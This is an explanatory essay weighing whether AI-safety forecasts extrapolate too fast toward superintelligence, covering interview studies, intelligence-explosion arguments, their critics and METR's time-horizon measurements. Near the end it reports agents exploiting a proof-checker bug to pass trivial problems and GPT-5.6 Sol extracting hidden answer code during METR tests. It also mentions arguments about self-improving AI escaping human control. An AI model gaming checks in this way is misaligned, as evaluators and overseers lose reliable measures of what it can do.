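# Do AI-safety researchers extrapolate too quickly from current trends to superintelligence?

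## The objection and the steps it disputes

Artificial intelligence (AI) safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, and much of it concerns systems that nobody has built yet. Many AI-safety researchers expect AI to match people at nearly all mental work and then far surpass them, and some think this could happen within a few years. Critics reply that this expectation goes far beyond the evidence. They say researchers extrapolate from a series of improving systems to a machine unlike anything anyone has observed. To extrapolate is to infer values outside the range of the data, usually by extending a fitted curve into the future.

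Human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), can do almost all cognitive tasks about as well as a skilled person. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans, or than large organisations of humans, across nearly all cognitive tasks. Both definitions require breadth, so a chess program that can beat every human but do nothing else meets neither.

Writers define human-level AI differently. For *Big Picture AI Safety*, McLean (2024) asked 17 AI-safety experts about AI that could do roughly all economically valuable cognitive tasks for less than a human costs. A system that matched a skilled lawyer but cost ten times as much would not meet that definition. The interviewees often said they preferred another definition and answered using that one instead. Two experts can therefore give different dates for "AGI" while expecting much the same systems.

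### What the sceptics object to

Some of the plainest statements of the objection come from effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Many of them rank AI among the world's most pressing problems, but *Why EAs are skeptical about AI Safety* (Trötzmüller, 2022) reports interviews with 22 who disagreed. Many of their arguments are about whether advanced AI would be dangerous, which is a separate question, but several are about whether it is coming.

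One interviewee said the usual argument starts from today's narrow systems, which are already powerful at particular things, and adds that somebody could in theory build a general system that does anything. The interviewee did not rule out a general system, but thought people who make this argument understate how hard it may be to get from narrow systems to a general one.

Another interviewee discussed GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, and considered its skill at imitating human language poor evidence that superintelligence was any closer. This person argued that current algorithms capture statistical relationships, that general intelligence also requires something else, and that because nobody yet knows what that is, progress in capturing statistical relationships is no sign of progress on the missing part. A similar remark compared people who worry now to people who might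 have worried in 1997, when IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. The speaker admitted that this could look like moving the goalposts.

Another disputed step is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors and each improvement helps produce the next. One interviewee had seen no evidence of this, arguing that a system trained to get better at one thing does so without then improving itself at everything else.

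All this dates from July 2022, and far stronger language models have appeared since. Anyone repeating the remark about GPT-3 has to restate it for those models, but the reasoning behind it does not depend on GPT-3. Someone who thinks an ingredient is missing can apply that reasoning to any system that still seems to lack it.

Trötzmüller's interviews are a good catalogue of objections, but they do not settle whether the objections are right. He recruited through a Reddit forum, two Slack channels and a Facebook group, inviting people who thought the worries were overblown. He then interviewed only those who doubted that general AI could plausibly cause human extinction, or who thought that effective altruism overrated AI safety. The 22 interviews therefore cannot show how common scepticism is among effective altruists. Nor do they show which arguments are common among sceptics, because he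 did not count them, and he warns that all the entries under one heading sometimes come from a single person. Half of the interviewees had spent between 10 and 50 hours on the subject in their lives, and 55% did not work with AI. The interviews left his own views largely unchanged.

### A related complaint from inside the field

McLean, by contrast, interviewed 17 people who worked on AI safety. All were at least partly persuaded that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or permanent damage to humanity's prospects. Between March 2023 and February 2024, he asked them, among other things, what mistakes their own movement had made. Nine were concerned that it had relied too heavily on the theoretical arguments in Eliezer Yudkowsky's blog series, the Sequences, and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

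It is tempting to add these nine to the sceptics' side, and I think most of the temptation comes from the word "theoretical".

Jamie Bernardi, one of the interviewees, argued that the older writings described an agent that would reason its way to general intelligence from first principles, whereas today's systems get their abilities from enormous amounts of training data. If such a system came to seek power, it might have learned to do so from humans. This objection concerns what kind of machine to expect and why it might be dangerous, so someone who fully accepts it can still expect human-level AI within ten years.

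Seven of McLean's experts did expect the first human-level AI to be roughly a scaled-up language model with some changes, while four expected something quite different. Adam Gleave broadly shared the wish for more empirical work but warned that the field could go too far in that direction. The figure of nine is a minimum, since not every topic came up in every interview. The sample also included nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which many interviewees criticised. Surveys of hundreds or thousands of researchers are a better guide to the spread of opinion.

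Daniel Filan came closer to the sceptics' objection. He pointed out that, not long ago, many people thought the first general system would resemble AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. Now that language models get the attention, people expect them to scale all the way to a general system, and they may be making the same mistake. Gleave had the more concrete worry that developers will eventually run out of training data, perhaps before their systems reach human level. Some people within AI safety therefore share the doubts about extrapolation.

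### Too little data, or too much trust in it

People who say that AI-safety researchers get ahead of the evidence can mean either of two things.

Some critics mean that the claims have too little data behind them. One of Trötzmüller's interviewees wanted a peer-reviewed paper, with trials, on a preliminary model of AGI, and had never seen one. Another complained that the probabilities writers attach to AI risk come from somebody's belief rather than from research.

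Others accept that there are data but object that forecasters trust them too much. One interviewee cited Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The interviewee said it held until 2016, after which engineers ran into more and more obstacles. While a trend is continuing, it is hard to know which obstacles people can overcome and which are physical limits.

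Answering the complaint that forecasts of superintelligence rest on theory rather than data may not answer the complaint that they extrapolate too quickly. Suppose that a system's score on some open-ended test has doubled every year for five years, a 32-fold rise. A forecast of five more doublings, to 1,024 times the starting score, requires assuming that whatever drove the first five will keep working. More careful measurement of past scores would not show that it will. A defender of the forecast has to explain why the growth should go on, perhaps because investment keeps rising or because AI systems have begun to help with AI research. Unless the defender can measure those things as well, the explanation is theory, which is what the person who asked for data objected to.

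A critic can consistently make both complaints. There may be ample data on language models and none on superintelligence, so the forecaster would be using a trend in one thing to predict another. But the two complaints call for different evidence, and a critic who switches between them after each reply makes the objection impossible to answer.

### The four steps

The inference from today's systems to superintelligence has four steps:

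1. Measured progress is real. Rising scores reflect rising ability, and are not mainly a product of memorised answers or flattering tests.
2. Progress continues, for long enough and fast enough to matter.
3. It reaches human level across the board, including on tasks for which nobody has a good test.
4. It goes far beyond human level, to superintelligence.

A critic can accept that measured progress is real and still reject any of the later steps. Chess programs, for example, kept improving measurably until they were far better than the best human players, but they could still only play chess. McLean makes the same point with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that is far better than any human at Go but whose method does not carry over to tasks outside games of that kind. The interviewee who thought the jump from narrow to general systems was understated disputed the third step. The one who saw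 no sign of self-improvement disputed a common reason for believing the fourth.

Doubts also add up across the steps. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader is 95% sure that measured progress is real, 80% sure that it will continue if it is real, 60% sure that it will then reach human level across the board, and 60% sure that it will then go far beyond. This reader finds every step more likely than not, but the probability that all four hold is only about 27%, so the reader should still bet against the inference as a whole. The probability of superintelligence itself could be higher, because it could also come from some new method after the present trend has stalled.

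AI may not reach human level first and then go beyond it, because it improves at different tasks at different rates. Ryan Greenblatt told McLean that he saw about a 40% chance that the first systems to automate most human labour would seem much stupider than people in some ways and much smarter in others. Richard Ngo noted that AI was very good at short tasks and got worse as tasks grew longer. He said he was extrapolating from this when he expected that a system able to work alone for a month would already have published theoretical physics papers. If he is right, AI will reach human level only when it can do the tasks that are hardest for it, and by then it will be far better than people at many others.

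The experts also disagreed about how quickly superintelligence would follow once AI could do AI research. Four thought a very fast transition likely, and one thought it unlikely. Ajeya Cotra expected the transition to take between several months and a couple of years, while David Krueger thought less than a month was highly plausible. The experts gave these judgements in conversation, and nobody had fitted them to data.

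All four steps could hold and still take a century, so "soon" is a further claim. One of Trötzmüller's sceptics accepted that AGI might become possible in the next 70 to 80 years, but thought this unlikely. Another would have favoured a lot of work on AI safety if persuaded that AGI was about 20 years away. Filan told McLean that it would be "pretty weird" if human-level AI were more than a hundred years away, and that the next ten years were possible. A sceptic and a safety researcher may agree on the outcome but disagree about what to do now, solely because they expect it at different times.

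### Where the two sides part

Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, tried to locate such disagreements systematically. They used interviews released between April 2018 and March 2026 on the Lex Fridman podcast, whose guests include scientists and technologists. A group of language models extracted each guest's conclusions about AI risk and the premises behind them, then sorted the premises into five types: definitions, present facts, forecasts, causal claims and evaluations. The models then paired optimistic conclusions with pessimistic ones and looked for premises that could not both be true. A conflict counted as a root disagreement if resolving another conflict would not also resolve it.

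In the debate over existential risk, the speakers disagreed mostly about causes and forecasts. Causal claims made up 40% of the root disagreements and forecasts 26%, although forecasts were only 11% of the premises. Claims about present facts made up 39% of the premises but only 19% of the root disagreements.

Koçak and colleagues sorted the causal arguments in that debate under five questions, one of which is how quickly decisive AI capability can emerge. They class it as a matter of competing forecasts and physical models. The most common argument on the optimistic (here, unworried) side, made by ten speakers, was that progress so far is narrow and gradual, and that general intelligence may need breakthroughs beyond current deep learning. On the pessimistic side, nine speakers argued that scaling, breakthroughs and investment could bring superhuman AI before adequate safeguards exist, and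 ten described self-improving systems that escape human control. In terms of the four steps, the two sides mainly dispute whether progress continues, how far it goes and how fast.

Many other disagreements can depend on how quickly superintelligence is expected to emerge. The models compared Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, with Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who thinks that nobody can control superintelligence indefinitely. LeCun forecast that superintelligence would emerge gradually, through slightly smarter systems, leaving time to add safeguards. Yampolskiy forecast systems that keep improving and eventually modify themselves. Four of their six other disagreements followed from this one.

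In the comparison of the investor Marc Andreessen with Yudkowsky, by contrast, one of the two roots of disagreement was whether arguments for existential risk have any testable content, which is close to the complaint about too little data. The models labelled this a disagreement about facts. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that their five types do not separate disputes about the world from disputes about what counts as good grounds for a belief. The objection that researchers extrapolate too quickly is about grounds, so the low share of factual disagreements is weak evidence that the two sides read the existing data in the same way.

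The percentages also cover the whole existential-risk debate. The pace of AI development was the most common topic in the interviews, but the researchers did not run the paired comparison on it separately. Two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 extracted chains of reasoning without reservation, but this checked only the extraction, not how the disagreements were sorted. Podcast guests are not a representative sample of researchers. The study is most useful for distinguishing disagreements over forecasts, which can change as evidence accumulates, from causal disagreements, which need research and critical tests to narrow them.

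## Theoretical arguments for and against superintelligence following human-level AI

The best-known argument that superintelligence would follow human-level AI does not rely on measurements of AI progress, so objecting only to extrapolation from trends does not answer it. The objection that there is too little data is stronger.

### Good's argument

Good (1966), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument in three sentences. I. J. Good was a British statistician, and he was in favour of such machines: his paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building one early. Step by step, the argument runs:

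1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every person, however clever, at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. So an ultraintelligent machine would be better than any person at designing machines.
4. So it could design a machine better than itself, which could design a better one again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

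Step 1 is a definition, step 2 is hard to dispute, and step 3 follows from them. Step 4 needs more support, and the philosopher David Chalmers provided some in *The Singularity* (2010). He argued that because people designed the ultraintelligent machine and it is better at design than they are, it can design something better than the best people can design, and therefore better than itself.

The argument still has a gap, because Good compared the machine with individuals, whereas large teams build AI systems. A machine could out-think each engineer at a company and still design AI less well than they do together. Defining superintelligence as AI that surpasses whole organisations closes the gap but makes the first such machine much harder to build. Good also did not say how much each machine would improve on the last, and the improvements might shrink towards zero.

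### Chalmers's proportionality assumption

Chalmers rebuilt the argument so that opponents could see exactly what they had to deny. He has three premises:

- Equivalence: before long, there will be AI at least as intelligent as an average human.
- Extension: soon after that, there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- Amplification: soon after that, there will be superintelligence, which he describes as AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

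"Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. Every premise also has the proviso that nothing stops intelligent systems from using their ability to build others. A nuclear war, a ban or a lack of interest could stop them. Of the four steps from today's systems to superintelligence, the argument omits the first two, which are about measured progress. The equivalence premise replaces the third step, and the extension and amplification premises replace the fourth.

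Chalmers argued for equivalence on the grounds that the brain is a machine and that people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. He added that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers with foresight should manage it much faster. An opponent can answer that evolution needed enormous luck, or a history too complicated to repeat. Chalmers also conceded that people should be more cautious because pioneers of one AI method after another made optimistic predictions and were disappointed.

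The extension premise depends on whether the method that produces human-level AI is easy to improve. Biological reproduction produces human-level intelligence, but parents cannot have smarter children by getting better at reproducing. Likewise, making a brain simulation more accurate would not make it smarter than the brain. Chalmers thought machine learning would be easier to extend, since developers could improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer. Today's leading systems come from machine learning, so the premise looks somewhat more plausible now than it did in 2010.

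Amplification requires what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence always yields a proportional gain in the ability to design the next system. Suppose each generation of AI is 10% more intelligent than the one before. After 49 gains, the system is about 107 times as intelligent as the original. Chalmers also considered gains that halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on. Over infinitely many generations, these gains compound to a total of about 21%. Machines keep designing better machines in both cases, as Good described, but only the steady gains produce superintelligence.

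The gains could shrink more slowly than that and still undermine the argument. If they were 10%, 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on, with the tenth gain a tenth of the first, intelligence would rise without limit, but a hundredfold rise would take more than ten billion billion generations.

Chalmers offered little evidence that the gains would hold up. He suggested that a 10% gain in ability would probably bring breakthroughs that made the next gain larger. He also argued that Alan Turing's design ability was not so far above the average person's, yet Turing helped produce the computer, while the average person would have produced nothing important. He thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious obstacle of this kind, and he told his critics that the proportionality thesis was the most promising target. In a later reply to 26 commentaries, he was mildly disappointed that nobody had concentrated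 on it.

The thesis also depends on how one measures intelligence. If it holds on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of it, such as a logarithmic one. Chalmers therefore restated the argument without the word "intelligence". His version requires some ability, perhaps programming, that grows by helping to build systems with more of it, and other abilities that rise along with it. If programming ability exploded but scientific judgement did not rise with it, the resulting systems would be extraordinary programmers but not superintelligent.

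### Whether human level is a natural stopping point

Many people who argue that artificial superintelligence (ASI) would follow human-level AI think the argument needs much less self-improvement, because a machine at human level already has advantages that people lack. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, June 2026, since revised), written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, lists six of them. A digital system can take in and produce information faster than a person, think faster, hold more in working memory and move to better hardware. Its operators can copy it along with everything it has learned, and the copies can share their experience directly. More computing power increases all six advantages but does little to improve human thinking.

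If a system were exactly as good a researcher as one skilled person, and its developers ran a million copies at ten times human speed, the copies would together do ten million researcher-years of thinking in a year. Genewein and colleagues find it hard to argue that such an increase in research capacity would fall short of superintelligence, even though no single copy would be more skilled than that person.

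By their standard, a superintelligence should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with 2010 technology, and should need perhaps a tenth of the time. Their standard for AGI is only the level of the median human on most cognitive tasks, which is below a skilled person's ability. They therefore have to account for a larger gap between AGI and superintelligence than most accounts do. A million copies of a median-level AGI would be a large workforce, but they would not obviously be good at physics research.

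Chalmers treated increasing speed as a separate kind of explosion and did not count it as extra intelligence. Suppose that computing speed doubles after every two years of designers' work, and that the designers are themselves programs running on the latest computers. The next doubling takes two years, the one after takes one year, then six months, then three. The infinite series fits into four years. Chalmers acknowledged that physical limits would end the series long before that, but he saw no reason to think that human thought is anywhere near them. He thought it would be surprising if evolution had recently reached an upper bound on intelligence.

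The mathematical theory of ideal agents supports the same conclusion. Genewein and colleagues use a measure that defines intelligence as average performance across all tasks a computer could in principle pose, weighted toward simpler tasks. An ideal agent called AIXI has the highest possible score, and the scores below it form a continuous range in which the human level has no special status. No computer can run AIXI. Programs can approximate it and perform better with more computing power, but the brute-force versions need rapidly growing amounts for each further improvement. The theory implies that the maximum is very high but gives almost no indication of the resources needed to approach it.

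Alexander Lerchner, who co-wrote the report, has proposed a reason why individual systems might stop near human level. Today's models learn mainly from concepts that people have already formed. Genewein and colleagues think it highly improbable that a modern model trained on as much text as today's models, all of it from before Newton, would reason its way to general relativity. On this view, machines quickly absorb what people know and then slow down, because new concepts have to come from experiments, which are limited by the speed of physical processes. The rapid rise in test scores would then be a poor guide to future progress. The prediction about the pre-Newton model is an intuition, however, since nobody has trained such a model at today's scale. Even if it is right, large groups of human-level systems might go further than any one of them.

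There is thus a good case that the human level is not special, but this does not mean that AI would pass it quickly or cheaply.

### Thorstad's five reasons for doubt

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He takes this claim to require a long period of accelerating growth. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, and he does not claim that an intelligence explosion is physically impossible. In an earlier working paper, Thorstad (2022) called the growth assumptions "implausible". In the published version he calls them "undersupported", a milder charge that puts the burden of proof on the claim's proponents.

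His five reasons all bear on the amplification premise, but they damage different parts of it.

Thorstad thinks it improbable from the outset that machine intelligence will grow hyperbolically, so he asks proponents for correspondingly strong evidence. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage growth rate itself keeps rising, rather than staying constant as in exponential growth. In one such model from Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a machine's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. As a warning, Thorstad cites a well-known model from 1960, which projected the hyperbolic growth of world population forward and got an infinite population in 2026. The United Nations projection he uses levels off at around 11 billion by 2100.

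The demand for extraordinary evidence seems fair against Bostrom's 18 months, but Chalmers allowed decades. A hundredfold gain over 50 years requires growth of a little under 10% a year, with no acceleration. Thorstad regards even sustained exponential growth as a strong assumption, but it is far weaker than Bostrom's. The demand therefore applies to the claim that superintelligence will follow soon, and the sooner a forecaster expects it, the stronger the evidence needed.

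The next reason is that good ideas get harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the United States, a billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s, but fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold, and the industry kept Moore's law going only by using far more labour and money. If AI research behaves the same way, equal effort will produce ever smaller gains, which counts directly against proportionality.

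Genewein and colleagues answer with the same eighteen-fold figure. Training eighteen times as many human researchers takes years, while running eighteen times as many artificial ones might take hours if an organisation diverts its existing computers to them, or weeks if it has to install new ones. Thorstad had anticipated an answer of this kind, arguing that new ideas become harder to find whoever is looking for them. Both points can be true, and the outcome then depends on whether the supply of researchers grows faster than the difficulty of the research. Difficulty rises with each discovery, so a larger workforce also reaches the harder problems sooner. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that their answer covers only the thinking part of research. Artificial researchers would still have to run experiments and wait for the results.

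Waiting is an example of Thorstad's third reason, bottlenecks. If a process spends nine-tenths of its time on steps that machines can make instantaneous and one-tenth on a step that nobody can speed up, the whole process becomes only ten times faster. Building chip factories, mining materials and generating electricity could each be the slow step. Thorstad concludes that a single remaining bottleneck would slow self-improvement, and he is surely right. But a tenfold speed-up would still fit ten years of AI research into one, so bottlenecks, though a strong argument against an intelligence explosion within days, are a much weaker one against superintelligence within decades.

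Thorstad's fourth reason is physical limits. The transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom, denser chips are harder to keep cool, and a new semiconductor plant costs billions of dollars. He expects any other route to better AI to run into limits eventually. Chalmers accepted that most feedback loops in nature run out of resources, but he thought that foreseeable energy supplies would last through many generations of superhuman AI. They disagree about where the limits lie. Physical limits undermine the amplification premise only if they stop growth before superintelligence, and Thorstad does not try to show that they would.

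Thorstad's last reason is that ability grows more slowly than the resources put into it. The number of transistors on the best chips rose from 3,500 in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. In each field, the computing power used grew exponentially, while performance improved only linearly. If intelligence behaves like this, exponential growth in intelligence would require even faster growth in computing power.

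This seems the most damaging of the five for an intelligence explosion, because on this account even rapid growth in hardware never produced explosive gains in ability. But that conclusion depends on how ability is measured. In chess and Go, each fixed increase in Elo rating multiplies a player's odds of beating a given opponent by a fixed factor, so linear growth in rating is exponential growth in odds. Linear growth in rating was also enough for chess programs to surpass every human player. Sublinear returns could slow the amplification of intelligence, but they could keep it from reaching superintelligence only if growth in computing power also ended.

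Thorstad also replied to Chalmers that Turing is a single case from the very beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. He added that Turing was an exceptional designer and that many people more intelligent than Turing could not have done what he did, so the case does not show that intelligence and design ability rise together.

In Bostrom's model, the rate at which AI improves equals the design effort that goes into it divided by the difficulty of making progress. Growth becomes explosive when effort rises and difficulty falls as the machine becomes more intelligent. To support the claim that difficulty falls, Bostrom cited Moore's law combined with software advances, assuming that effort had stayed roughly constant. But research effort on chips had multiplied, so Thorstad argues that the record points to rising difficulty. Thorstad's argument is stronger on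 the history of hardware.

Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, criticised the classic arguments in a 2020 interview with the *80,000 Hours Podcast*, though he still thought that risks from AI deserved serious work. He objected to the picture of one system going from unremarkable to vastly superhuman while the rest of the world stays much the same. He expected abilities to arrive gradually and unevenly. Improving AI involves many different tasks, and machines would probably take them over a few at a time, so there might be no single moment when self-improvement begins. This weakens the idea, used by both Good and Chalmers, that an intelligence explosion follows once one machine crosses a threshold. It leaves open whether progress would speed up as machines took over more of the tasks.

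### Four pathways and their frictions

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein et al.) describes four pathways beyond human-level AI, which could run in parallel and reinforce one another. This account is closer to Garfinkel's than to Good's because it doesn't depend on a single decisive machine.

Developers could simply continue scaling, with more computing power, more data and larger models. The supply of good human text may run out later this decade, according to an estimate the report cites. Shortages of money, energy and chips may also limit scaling, and larger systems spend more of their time moving data between processors. Models can generate training data for their successors, much as AlphaZero learned from games against itself. But a game has clear rules for who won, and naive training on a model's own output can make the next model worse.

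New paradigms are another possible pathway. Genewein and colleagues report fairly broad agreement that current methods will not reach even human-level AI without additions, such as the ability to keep learning after training. Some of these additions may be modest extensions of current methods, while others might require a different architecture or way of training. Genewein and colleagues consider such shifts nearly impossible to predict. The sceptics who told Trötzmüller that today's systems lack some essential ingredient would expect further progress to depend entirely on this pathway.

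Superintelligence might also emerge from collectives of human-level agents that divide up work like the staff of a company. Human organisations benefit from the variety of their members, and nobody knows how much of that benefit a group of near-identical copies could get. Groups also have to coordinate, and errors can spread through them. Only some problems can be split into a million parts, so it is unclear what share of research and development a collective could handle.

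The last pathway is recursive improvement, which can work through better code and chip designs, data and tools that later systems learn from, or a more efficient division of labour. Genewein and colleagues consider evaluation among the most plausible sources of friction here. A system that improves itself needs to tell improvements from mistakes, and people cannot easily grade work that is better than their own.

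In one case study, a group of AI agents had to prove increasingly hard mathematical conjectures. One agent discovered a bug in the automated proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and the trick soon spread through the group. Some agents objected and tried to alert the organisers. If a self-improvement process had a flaw like this in its scoring, its scores could rise rapidly without any real improvement.

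Governments or companies could also deliberately slow any of the four pathways, perhaps after an accident. Chalmers thought that if an explosion didn't happen, the most likely reason would be that people lacked the motivation to build such systems or actively tried to prevent them. Genewein and colleagues suggest possible countermeasures to most of the frictions they list, and leave the size of each friction as an open research question. That is reasonable, but it means readers can't use the list to determine whether the countermeasures will overcome the frictions.

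### The effective-compute estimate

Genewein and colleagues do put a number on one input. Effective compute is computing power adjusted for better algorithms: if a new method gets the same result with a third of the computation, it counts as though the hardware had tripled. They multiply three annual growth factors:

- 1.5 for hardware, because the amount of computation a dollar buys has grown at about this rate for six decades.
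- 2.5 for investment, the approximate growth in spending on computing hardware over the last decade.
- 3 for algorithms, because the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance has fallen to about a third each year. Part of the evidence is the falling cost of matching AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012.

The product is 11.25, which they round down to 10. Ten years of tenfold growth would multiply effective compute by ten billion.

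Small changes in these factors make a large difference over a decade, and Genewein and colleagues warn that the uncertainties compound. They also cite an estimate of 6 for algorithms. Using 6 instead of 3 doubles the annual rate and makes the ten-year total about a thousand times larger, at more than 30 trillion. If investment stopped growing and the other factors stayed the same, the annual rate would be 4.5 and the total about 3.4 million.

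The algorithm factor measures how much less computing new methods need to reproduce an old result, not how much those savings will improve the most advanced systems. Cheaper versions of existing abilities could still change a great deal. If the cost of running a fixed AI workload fell fourfold each year, a job that needs a billion dollars of computing today would cost just under a thousand dollars in ten years. But making today's AI cheap and plentiful would not necessarily lead to superintelligence.

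Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that exponential growth in effective compute could produce anything from linear to exponential growth in frontier capabilities. With effective compute growing tenfold a year, ability would rise by ten equal steps in a decade if each tenfold increase added one step, or ten-billion-fold if ability were proportional to compute. Thorstad's argument about sublinear returns concerns where actual growth falls within this range, and Genewein and colleagues' estimate of effective compute is not evidence against it.

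Recursive improvement could make growth even faster, possibly hyperbolic. The authors expect frictions to eventually slow any such growth, producing an S-shaped curve. They do not know when this would happen for the automation of AI research, which they say has only just begun.

### Possibility without a date

There is a good theoretical case that superintelligence is possible. No known law limits intelligence to the human level, and machines could surpass it by being copied and run faster, without any mysterious leap. The theoretical conditions for an intelligence explosion are a method of building AI that people can extend, returns to intelligence that do not shrink too quickly, other abilities that improve along with design ability, and nobody both willing and able to stop the process. A sceptic can use this list to specify which condition they expect to fail.

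The theoretical arguments do not provide a timeline. According to Chalmers, Good predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000, Yudkowsky in 1996 predicted a singularity by 2021, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil in 2005 predicted human-level AI by 2030. Chalmers would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades of 2010, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100. He distrusted forecasts that extrapolated from hardware, because he thought the main obstacle was finding the right algorithms. Yudkowsky later stopped endorsing his 1996 prediction and the hardware argument behind it.

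Chalmers therefore did not extrapolate too quickly from current trends, since he did not rely on them and allowed centuries. The criticism can apply when someone also predicts how fast progress will be. Growth models of the feedback from AI to AI research can estimate that speed from assumptions, but only after someone has measured how quickly the returns diminish. Genewein and colleagues also based their tenfold figure on past trends in hardware, spending and algorithms. They consider scaling the only one of their four pathways with a history that forecasters can use to fit a model.

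## Fitting curves to AI progress

People forecasting when AI will reach human level often start from a chart by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. The chart plots the length of the software tasks that leading models can complete against the models' release dates, and that length has grown roughly exponentially since 2019. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, has called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. The arguments for and against the claim that researchers extrapolate too quickly both depend heavily on this curve.

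### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) measures AI ability by task length because it has no maximum, whereas a percentage score cannot keep doubling because it stops at 100. The paper uses 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that take people between one second and 16 hours.

METR first pays skilled professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to attempt the tasks with the same instructions and tools as the AI, and times them. It defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, so successful attempts of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours.

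METR then runs each model on the tasks and fits an S-shaped logistic curve to its chance of success against the logarithm of task length. If a task takes a person time t, the fitted probability is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here β controls how sharply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the model's time horizon, the task length at which its probability of success is 50%. For a model with a 60-minute horizon and β = 1, the formula gives an 80% chance of success on tasks that take a person 15 minutes and a 20% chance on tasks that take four hours.

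Finally, METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line. A straight line on this plot means that the horizon grows exponentially, and its slope gives the doubling time. In the original study, release date accounted for 98% of the variation in the logarithms.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours. Models are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The even chance of success is an average across such tasks, and the chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people METR times are also new to each task, so an employee who knows the project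 might need much less than two hours.

### The values and the doubling times

In January 2026, METR (2026) published new estimates from an enlarged suite of 228 tasks. The table gives some of them, followed by later figures for Claude Opus 4.6 from Lee (2026), *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, and for Claude Mythos Preview from The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

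| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (February 2025) | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 (April 2025) | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025) | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
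| Claude Mythos Preview (2026) | at least 16 hours | |

Estimates of how fast the time horizon is growing depend on the starting year. METR's January figures give a doubling time of 196 days for models released since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Over a year, these rates mean growth of about 3.6-fold, 7-fold and 17-fold.

Part of the speed-up comes from the change of tasks. The doubling time since 2024 was 109 days on the old suite and 89 days on the new one. With the new tasks, METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the trend steeper even though the models were the same. METR thinks the difficulty of the new tasks is distributed slightly differently. Both suites still show faster growth after 2024 than over the whole period, so the acceleration is probably real, but 89 days is not a precise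 constant.

METR also treats the human time for each task as exactly known, although it may rest on one or two attempts. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data without that assumption, and the doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times as large as the spread between individual people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

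The measured growth rate can be more reliable than the individual values because an error that multiplies every horizon by 2.3 doesn't change the doubling time. If horizons double every four months, a factor of 2.3 equals about five months of progress. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used more skilled people on the harder tasks. If it did, a typical person would need longer for those tasks than METR estimated, and growth would be faster than measured.

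### Where the task suite runs out

METR needs both tasks that a model passes and tasks that it fails to estimate the model's horizon, and by early 2026 it was running short of tasks that models failed. Of its 228 tasks, only 31 take a person at least eight hours, and only five take at least 16. METR had timed people on just five of the 31 and relied on estimates for the rest. It now warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable, and METR researcher David Rein told readers of the Opus 4.6 estimate that METR was serious in calling the measurement extremely noisy.

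Cheating also makes time horizons harder to measure. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The Decoder reports that the estimated horizon was 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted such attempts. METR considered neither estimate reliable. They differ by more than four and a half doublings, or about 18 months of progress if the horizon doubles every four months.

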